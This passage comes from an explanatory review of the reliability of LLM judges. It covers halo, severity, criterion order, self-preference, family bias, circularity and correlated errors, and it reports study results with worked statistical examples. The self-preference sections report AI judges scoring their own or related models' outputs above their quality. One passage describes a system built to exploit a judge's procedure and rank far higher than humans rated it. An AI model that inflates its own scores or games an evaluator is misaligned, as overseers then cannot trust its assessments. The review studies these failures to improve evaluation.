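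The study has no human scores on the same five criteria, which would help to separate these explanations. The judges' correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style would be unremarkable if people's scores for the same systems correlated at 0.90, but most of the overlap would need another explanation if people's scores correlated at 0.40. The study could have treated its four judges as four methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, although a halo effect common to all four would still look like a real correlation between the qualities. Newer models have since replaced all four judges.

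### An essay audit that reversed its own result

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares LLM judges with human raters on student essays. The study had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 essays, three times each. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. One judge became unavailable before the English scoring began. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. People wrote the essays, so the results may not fully apply to AI output.

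The judges' sub-scores for the five ENEM competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Trained raters' sub-scores on some of the English essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. These raw correlations reflect both halo and a real relation between the qualities, since good writers tend to do several things well. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistic meant to remove the real relation.

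A many-facet Rasch model predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual sub-score minus that prediction. If a judge's overall impression of an essay is higher than its estimated quality warrants, and this raises all five sub-scores, the five residuals are positive together. Sunkavalli therefore measured halo as the average correlation between residuals across all pairs of competencies.

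In the pre-registered comparison, the judges averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, while trained raters averaged 0.148 on two sets of English essays. The difference exceeded the required margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and the two groups had scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics. The human average also combines very different results from the two sets, 0.00 to 0.07 in set 7 and 0.26 in set 8.

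Sunkavalli then had the judges score sets 7 and 8 on the raters' own traits, and fitted one model per set to the judges and the raters together:

| Essays | Judges: range (median) | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone rater on either set, which reverses the first result.

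The trained raters' residual halo changed just as much, rising from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the judges were added to the model, even though the raters' scores stayed the same. The residual depends on the estimate of each essay's quality, and that estimate depends on which raters the model is fitted to.

A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each rater's overall impression of an essay departs from its true quality with a variance of 1, and each sub-score adds an independent error, also with a variance of 1. With many raters in the model, the departures average out, so the estimated quality is close to the truth. Each rater's residuals then contain the whole departure, and they correlate across sub-scores at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. With only two raters, the estimate absorbs the average of their departures. Each rater's residuals then contain only half the difference between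 the two departures, which has a variance of 0.5, so the correlation falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 even though the raters score as before.

If the two raters share a mistaken impression, the estimated quality includes all of it and the residuals show no halo. The statistic can also overstate people's halo when 11 judges outnumber two people, because the estimate is then close to the judges' consensus. If the people notice a strength that the judges overlook, the people's sub-scores all exceed the prediction, and the statistic counts this as halo. The same-instrument check is therefore good evidence against the first result, but poor evidence that judges have less halo than people.

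Sunkavalli draws a similarly limited conclusion and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a registered plan. The check came only after the first result was known, in response to an outside review, and Sunkavalli concedes that a clear failure of the hypothesis might not have led to such a check.

### One call or several

A developer may be able to reduce a judge's halo by requesting each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this in an exploratory part of the audit, using six cheaper judges and 125 essays. Separate calls reduced median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

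Part of that reduction may come from random error. The judges ran at a setting that lets replies vary, so a judge might be slightly generous throughout one reply and slightly strict throughout the next. In a joint call, that variation moves all five sub-scores together. In separate calls, it moves each one independently, which lowers the correlation between residuals even if the judge's lasting impression of the essay affects the scores just as much. Averaging several runs of each format would remove most of this variation and show how much halo remains.

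Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of systems largely held, so they concluded that their findings were not caused by scoring the criteria together. The ranking is a weak test of that conclusion, because a system that is much worse than the rest will stay at the bottom either way, even if separate scoring halves the halo effect in the scores of individual answers. Their result is compatible with the other study's, which measured the relation between sub-scores rather than the ranking of systems.

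Less halo is useful only if the sub-scores still measure their traits. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared how well scores from each format agreed with human scores across 13 combinations of essay prompt and trait. The table counts the combinations in which one format's scores agreed significantly better.

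| Judge | Separate calls better | No significant difference | One call better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11 | 2 | 0 |

None of these differences exceeded 0.06 on Kendall's tau. The effect was far larger when the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. Agreement with people was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama with separate calls, but 0.17 for both with one call. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges were heavily biased towards "yes" when they answered all the questions together. The lower agreement need not be halo, because when a judge answers "yes" to nearly everything, its answers vary too little to show much correlation with anything.

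Higher agreement on each trait also does not prove better separation, as the results of Bannò, Knill and Gales show. The most informative experiment would compare scores from both formats with human scores and test whether separate calls widen the gap between same-trait and different-trait agreement.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score nine sets of human-scored material, either one criterion per request or the whole rubric in one request. The format did not change their main conclusions, but those concerned the judges' accuracy and shared errors, not halo. They mainly used single-criterion scoring, as a precaution against halo, and report that it multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less. Scoring each criterion in its own request is a sensible default, though it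 doesn't guarantee that the judge will assess each quality separately.

### Earlier scores in the same reply

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. When a judge scores several qualities in one reply, its score for coherence can therefore directly influence its score for relevance, which is called anchoring. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) examined how a judge's score for one quality varied with the score it had just given for another. Because the qualities themselves might be correlated, they also had the judge score the same summaries with coherence at different places in the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed less with expert scores when they came later in the reply. Real correlation between the qualities can't explain this decline.

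The order of criteria also affects the scores newer models give. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, rotating the order of the criteria. A criterion's average score depended significantly on its position in 58 of 60 tests. The largest shift was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries.

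If the order of criteria shifts every output's score by the same amount, correlations don't change, so order matters for halo only if it affects some outputs more than others. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that it does. Averaging over different orders improved agreement with people in six of 12 comparisons across judges and datasets, with the largest gain from 0.20 to 0.29. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so shuffling the criteria is an easy precaution when they must be scored together.

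*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reversed the order of eight criteria for judging business ventures. The scores changed significantly (at the 5% level) on all eight criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but on only five for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5-mini, so the later models were less sensitive to order.

Changing the order still leaves the judge's earlier scores tied to the quality of the output. A cleaner test would insert a random earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this for a related problem, showing a judge a random score that a previous judge supposedly gave. Because that score carries no information about the answer, any influence it has on the new score must be anchoring. Another condition calls the answer a revision without giving a score, which separates the effect of the number from the effect of the label. The same approach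 could test anchoring between criteria by fixing a random coherence score at the start of the judge's reply and recording the relevance score that follows.

### Judges that confuse the criteria

A judge may also have a poor grasp of how criteria differ, which could explain why scores overlap even when they come from separate calls and anchoring can't be the cause. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this by damaging texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality. If an edit adds grammatical errors but leaves the content intact, the fluency score should fall and the relevance score should not. They first wrote clear definitions for 11 common criteria, to rule out vague wording as the cause, and had people check the effects of the edits, but the judges still confused criteria.

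This kind of experiment avoids the main weakness of correlational studies. The edit changes one quality and holds the others steady, so a change in another quality's score can't come from a real correlation between the qualities. But the experiment doesn't show whether the judge was influenced by its overall impression or misunderstood the criterion. A clearer definition might correct a misunderstanding but would do little to reduce the influence of an overall impression.

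Many evaluations don't define their criteria consistently. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the fluency instructions in three papers that used LLM judges on SummEval. One paper used the original definition, one used a new definition, and one gave none. A high correlation between scores for fluency and another quality could therefore result from a definition of fluency broad enough to include that quality.

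### What correlations cannot detect

The correlation between a judge's scores and human scores does not measure severity, a rater's constant tendency to score lower or higher than others. In the essay audit, judges with similar correlations with the human scores on the ENEM essays (0.47 to 0.56) had average scores that differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

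| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with human scores, but their average scores differ by 149 points. The correlations don't reveal halo either, because they use total scores, which don't show whether the sub-scores were distinct. Nova 2 Lite has more than three times the residual halo of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly the same correlation.

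The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data don't identify the raters. The zero point is therefore uncertain, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on it. On the English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' spread was 15% to 33%. Part of that difference arises because a group of 11 judges is more likely to include an extreme value than a pair of raters. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which don't have this problem, and found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the raters.

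Severity matters most when a score has to pass a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the average difference between Nova Lite's scores and the human scores, and subtracted it from Nova Lite's. Wrongful failures fell to 10% of essays, but 16% now passed wrongly. Subtracting a constant corrects the judge's average but not its disagreements with the human scores on particular essays.

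A variance decomposition shows the relative size of these errors. It divides the variance in single total scores on the ENEM essays into the following parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Severity of the judges | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Variation between repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay prompts | 3.5% |
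| Changes in a judge's severity between prompts | 1.0% |

Differences in severity between judges account for 16.7% of the variance but don't affect correlations. Single scores from two of the judges should therefore correlate at about 0.72 on average, which is the variance due to essays and prompts (60.2%) divided by all the variance except that due to severity (83.3%). If severity counts as error, as it should with a fixed pass mark, the corresponding figure is 0.60.

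Halo is counted in the 14.3% for disagreements about particular essays. If a judge's impression of an essay adds 20 points to each of the five sub-scores, the total rises by 100. If the sub-scores instead had unrelated errors of about 20 points each, some would cancel and the total would typically be off by about 45. Halo can therefore distort a total score more than trait-specific errors of the same size.

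Repeating the calls and averaging the results reduces only the 7.8% due to variation between runs, and leaves severity and halo in place.

Severity may also depend on the quality of the essay. On average, judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human rater overrated. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. Uniform compression would not show up in a correlation, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

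An update to the judge model can change its severity as well. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on the same essays. A developer who switched versions midway through a project would see scores fall even if quality had not changed. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit with high probability. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

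## How does a judge's taste for its own style inflate apparent validity?

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or outputs like them, higher than their quality warrants. Unlike severity, it raises only some of a judge's scores, so it can distort correlations in the same way as a bonus for length.

A judge may give its own answers high scores because it recognises them as its own, or because it favours any text that resembles its own writing. Its answers may also be better, in which case the high scores are correct.

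### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied the first possibility with summaries of news articles. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when it was paired with one by another model or a person. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all chose their own summaries disproportionately often. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and trained other copies on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. Across the resulting models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

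The researchers don't regard this correlation as proof that recognition causes the preference. They came closer to a causal test by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

A judge can also favour its own text without recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model and is usually low for the model's own writing. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Four of the six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, four of the six also chose their own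 answers about as often as other models' answers. Judges could therefore favour their own text because it is familiar.

Newer evidence suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other outputs within the quarter of outputs that had the lowest perplexity. The ratio, where 1 would mean no self-preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, so matching on perplexity nearly removed the effect for health questions but not for programming. On the programming tasks, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. Recognizing an output could increase self-preference, but a judge might also be more inclined to claim an output that it already rates highly.

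### Is the judge's own answer simply better?

Wataoka and colleagues also estimated the size of GPT-4's self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers used the difference, 0.52, as their measure of the bias.

An unbiased judge could produce a difference this large. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the actual data. The judge agrees with 90% of those votes but only 36% of votes for the other answer, a difference of 0.54. The difference arises because most votes against GPT-4 are people's mistakes, which the judge usually doesn't repeat.

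Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They called self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer was the correct one and harmful when only the other answer was correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

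These figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B's answer was rarely the wrong one in such a pair. The first figure is also weak evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always chose its own answer would score just as well on it if its answers were usually right.

The 86% might have little to do with authorship either. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the reference answer and replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge just can't tell which answer is better, it should choose the substitute about as often as it chose its own.

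On average, confusion of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies. Half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% was very unevenly distributed, as these examples show:

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing own inferior answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
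| Qwen2.5-72B | factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

GPT-4's negative result contradicts the earlier finding on news summaries, but GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favours the same style as GPT-4, the GPT-4 summaries it rejected may have been those that lacked this style. When the substitute comes from a related model, subtracting its result also removes any preference for the model family's style along with the confusion. The 10.4% therefore measures the judge's preference for its own answers and may miss some of its preference for similar ones.

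The two studies also disagree about whether having judges write out their reasoning first reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the substitute as a control, found inconsistent effects, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

For open-ended answers, researchers need some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers on six qualities. Three trained people also scored each answer on every quality. The researchers fitted a regression of this form:

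judge's score = judge's severity + slope × human score + own-output bonus + family bonus + error

They also allowed for general differences between the qualities. The own-output bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The bonus was largest on logical correctness for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most negative on faithfulness for Llama 3 8B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also treats the bias as one that can be positive or negative.

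The bonuses were small, but average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, about the size of the bonus.

Noise in the human scores can make a real difference in quality look like self-preference in this regression. Suppose a judge's own answers are truly better by 0.20, the human scores have a reliability of 0.6 within each group of answers, and the true slope is 1. The regression then attributes only 0.12 to quality, and the other 0.08 appears as an own-output bonus. Agreement among the human raters was low by one measure (0.28), although that measure tends to be lower when scores bunch near the top of a scale. The main results still held when scores from another model family replaced the human ones.

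Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that the regression also assumes people and judges share any other preferences, such as one for length. If only the judge favours long answers and its own answers are short, the regression may miss its self-preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three outside LLM judges to define quality and finds that response style and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. A standard set by other LLMs has a similar weakness, because any preference they share with the judge being tested counts as quality.

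### What an own-family bonus does to the matrix

Suppose accuracy and clarity are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.25. Half the outputs come from the judge's own model family, which writes as well as the other family. The judge adds 0.5 to both scores of every output from its own family, and there is no random error.

The bonus is 0.5 for half the outputs and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25 and every output lies 0.25 away from that average. The variance of the bonus is therefore 0.25², or 0.0625. Since both scores contain the same bonus, it adds this amount to each variance and to their covariance:

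r = 0.0625 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.20

The judge's accuracy and clarity scores correlate at 0.20 even though the two qualities are unrelated. If a second judge gives the same bonus, the first judge's accuracy scores also correlate at 0.20 with the second judge's clarity scores. Changing the method doesn't lower the correlation, so accuracy and clarity appear truly related.

Contreras found a comparable problem with two methods that both rely on language models. LLM judges' ratings of models' behaviour converged with the models' own answers to a questionnaire, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Without the human ratings, someone could have concluded that the questionnaire was valid. Response length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the agreement between the judges and the questionnaire.

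The size of the effect depends on the mix of outputs. If the judge's family wrote 10% of them, the correlation would be 0.08. If it wrote all of them, every output would get the same bonus and the correlation would be zero. Calculating the correlation separately for each family also removes the bonus's effect, but it ignores any real difference between families.

Averaging each system's scores over many answers makes the problem worse. Suppose each quality has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.05 lies between systems and the rest between answers by the same system. Averaging removes most of the variance between answers but keeps the whole bonus. Across systems, scores for the two unrelated qualities then correlate at 0.0625 / (0.05 + 0.0625), or 0.56. A leaderboard can therefore be far more vulnerable to self-preference than a filter that scores single answers by the same systems.

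### When agreement with human ratings rises or falls

Random error makes the example more realistic. If it adds 0.25 to the variance of every score, the judge's correlations with a second scorer, which could be another judge or a panel of people, are as follows:

| Who gives a bonus of 0.5 | Same quality | Different qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither scorer | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Both, to the same family | 0.56 | 0.11 |
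| Only the judge | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Both, to opposite families | 0.33 | −0.11 |

When both scorers favour the same family, the validity coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.56, although neither scorer measures quality any better. The correlation between different qualities rises even more, which reveals the problem by narrowing the gap between the two columns from 0.50 to 0.44.

If the second scorer is a panel of people without this preference, the judge's bonus lowers its validity coefficient to 0.47. But people may well share some of the preference, perhaps because they also like the polished tone of a particular family. In this example, the judge's bonus raises its agreement with people once their own bonus for the same family exceeds about 0.12, a quarter of the judge's.

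Agreement can also rise when people have no bias but the favoured family is truly better. Suppose its outputs are better by 0.5 points on average. An unbiased judge then correlates with people at 0.56, and the judge with the bonus at 0.58. An output's family is now a useful clue to its quality. The bonus gives this clue extra weight, which partly makes up for the noise in the judge's assessment of the output itself. In this example, the bonus raises agreement once the family's true lead exceeds about a quarter of a point.

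The same bonus lowers the judge's correlation with people, from 0.56 to 0.47, if the favoured family's outputs are worse by 0.5, because it cancels the difference and the judge scores the two families as equals. A developer who validated a judge while the judge's own family was in the lead could find that it works less well once a competitor catches up, even if the judge has not changed.

### Why authors must be crossed with judges

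Many evaluations use only one judge. If that judge scores its own family's answers 0.9 higher than another family's, the difference could be due to quality, self-preference or both, and no calculation on its scores alone can separate them. The evaluator needs judges from at least two families to score answers from both. Here are invented average scores for such a design:

| | Answers by family A | Answers by family B |
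|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Judge from B | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Both judges give their own family's answers a bonus of 0.5, but family A's answers are also better by 0.4. Comparing scores along the rows therefore makes it seem that the judge from A favours its own family by 0.9 and the judge from B by only 0.1. Comparing scores down the columns holds the answers fixed, but the differences, 0.7 and 0.3, are still affected by severity, because the judge from B is stricter by 0.2.

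Subtracting one row's difference from the other's removes both problems. Family A's lead is 0.9 according to the first judge and −0.1 according to the second, and the difference of 1.0 is the sum of the two bonuses. Splitting it equally gives 0.5 each, but bonuses of 0.8 and 0.2 could produce the same scores if quality and severity were also different. Human ratings or a judge from a third family can help distinguish these cases if they don't favour either family.

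Panickssery and colleagues used similar reasoning when they had no human ratings. They paired models, had each one compare its own summary with the other's, and added up the two models' probabilities of choosing their own. If both judges applied the same standard, they would give each summary the same probability of being chosen, and the total would be 1. The totals were higher than 1. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also holds each response fixed and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by other judges.

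In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied the full crossing to four families of open models. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
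|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have misleadingly shown a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. These uncorrected figures correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. After correction, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points.

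The average effect was 6.7 points. The median gap between neighbouring systems in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 points, so a bias of this size could easily change a ranking. The true effect may be larger. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes the influence of order but also any family preference in them.

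They also checked their result against human labels. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model hardly changed the family effect (0.370 before and 0.382 after, on a log-odds scale). Because the annotators often disagreed, the labels may have missed small differences in quality.

### Why leaving out a judge's own outputs is not enough

A common precaution is to drop the scores a judge gives its own outputs. This counters a judge's preference for text it recognises as its own, but other models from the same family may write in a similar style. No judge in *Who Judges Matters* scored its own outputs, yet the family effect still appeared. In *Play Favorites*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT judges favoured other GPT models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias.

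Dropping the judge's own outputs may achieve little, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the judge wrote 20% of the outputs, related models wrote 30%, and outputs from both sources receive the bonus. Once the judge's outputs are dropped, related models account for 37.5% of the rest, so the variance of the bonus falls only from 0.0625 to 0.0586, and the correlation between the unrelated qualities falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

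Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges assigned, on average, about twice as much probability to each piece of a related model's answer as to each piece of an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, though the researchers don't present this as proof that familiarity causes the effect. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style explained none of the effect, but it would not pick up habits such as hedging or the use of lists.

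Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, advise using several judges and leaving out the votes of any that share lineage with the system being evaluated. They warn that some bias may remain because the training texts of different model families overlap. The crossed design also misses errors that judges from different families share, because it detects only differences between judges.

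### When the judge has helped to build the system

A developer may train a new model on text from one LLM and then use the same LLM as the judge. Even a careful record of who wrote each output can miss this connection, because the new model may have a different name and developer from the judge and so appear independent of it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined three cases: the judge and the model that produced the training data were the same model, were related by inheritance, or belonged to the same family. In all three, judges favoured the models trained on the related data.

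The judge can also help select what a system shows its users. Information retrieval offers the clearest evidence, because ranking documents for a search and judging their relevance are nearly the same task. Dietz and colleagues illustrate the danger using BM25, a traditional formula that ranks documents by matching words. If BM25's own top ten documents defined what was relevant, BM25 would get a perfect score.

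Dietz and colleagues tested a realistic version of this with systems submitted to a 2024 retrieval competition. They reordered each system's results with Umbrela, an LLM-based relevance judge, then scored the new rankings using both Umbrela's labels and human labels. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The two sets of scores ordered 18% of system pairs differently, more than twice the rate before the reordering.

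The reordering also improved results under human labels. Umbrela was therefore useful as part of a system, but it could no longer measure that system fairly. If it overrated a document, it could move the document up the ranking and then score the new ranking as better because of the same mistake.

Someone who knows how a judge works can also exploit it. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes how Clarke and Dietz built a competition entry by following the judge's procedure. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that the entry placed 5th under automatic evaluation and 28th under human assessment.

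Balog and colleagues ran an experiment of their own, comparing rankers built on LLMs with "oracle" rankings that they constructed from human relevance labels. These are some of the scores for 43 searches from 2019:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing documents in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
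| Best oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The oracle is well ahead when scored with human labels, but behind both LLM-based rankers when scored with Gemini's. The researchers interpret this as a strong bias towards LLM-based rankers. But the human-label scores are circular too, because the oracle was built from the same labels used to score it. If a person mistakenly marked a document as relevant, the oracle ranked it higher and got a better score for doing so. The reversal shows that rankings score better against labels made in a similar way, but it doesn't show how much of the LLM rankers' lead was undeserved. A second set of human labels, collected independently, would give a fairer comparison.

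The same study found no preference for text written by a related model. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote documents from 4,000 search-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not judge the new versions more relevant than the originals. The best oracle's score also stayed about the same when the rewritten text replaced the original (0.868 against 0.883 for the 2019 searches). The LLM rankers and judges therefore seem to have shared judgments about which documents answer a question, rather than a preference for a writing style. Relevance depends mainly on content, so this result may not extend to scores for clarity or tone.

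*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes a lack of empirical studies on circularity. An evaluator can still record which models generated a system's training data, filtered its outputs or ranked its results, and treat each as a possible author when crossing authors with judges. If every available judge has had one of these roles, human labels not used to build the system are the safer standard.

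## Does agreement among several judges show that they are right?

An evaluator who distrusts a single LLM judge can ask several and average their scores or take a majority vote. This reduces errors peculiar to one judge, because the other judges usually outvote it, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the judges make.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each judge's score contains an error with a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two judges correlate at c. The average error of k judges then has a variance of

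c + (1 − c) / k

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, and the first part stays:

| Judges | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Statisticians express the same loss as an effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. At c = 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1 / c, or 2.5.

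A large panel can also look far more trustworthy than it is. The judge in the bread example had a reliability of 0.72, half of it due to accuracy and half to length. If nine judges have the same loadings and the same preference for length, the reliability of their average is 0.96, but accuracy still makes up only 48% of its variance. Adding more judges could raise that share to at most 50%. Two such panels would agree almost perfectly, but half of that agreement would come from length.

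### Wrong answers that models have in common

Multiple-choice questions make shared errors easy to see, because there is an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

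Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Stronger evidence is that agreement depended on what the models had in common. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture.

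These shared errors distort evaluation when a judge model grades other models against its own answers. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so it understates the accuracy of stronger ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judges that marked free-form answers without a key. They first used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how much more two models' mistakes overlapped than would be expected by chance, given their accuracies. Nine judges then marked the free-form answers of 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 41%, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 51%.

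After controlling for a model's accuracy, its marks correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This result is observational, and Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

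### How many votes a panel is worth

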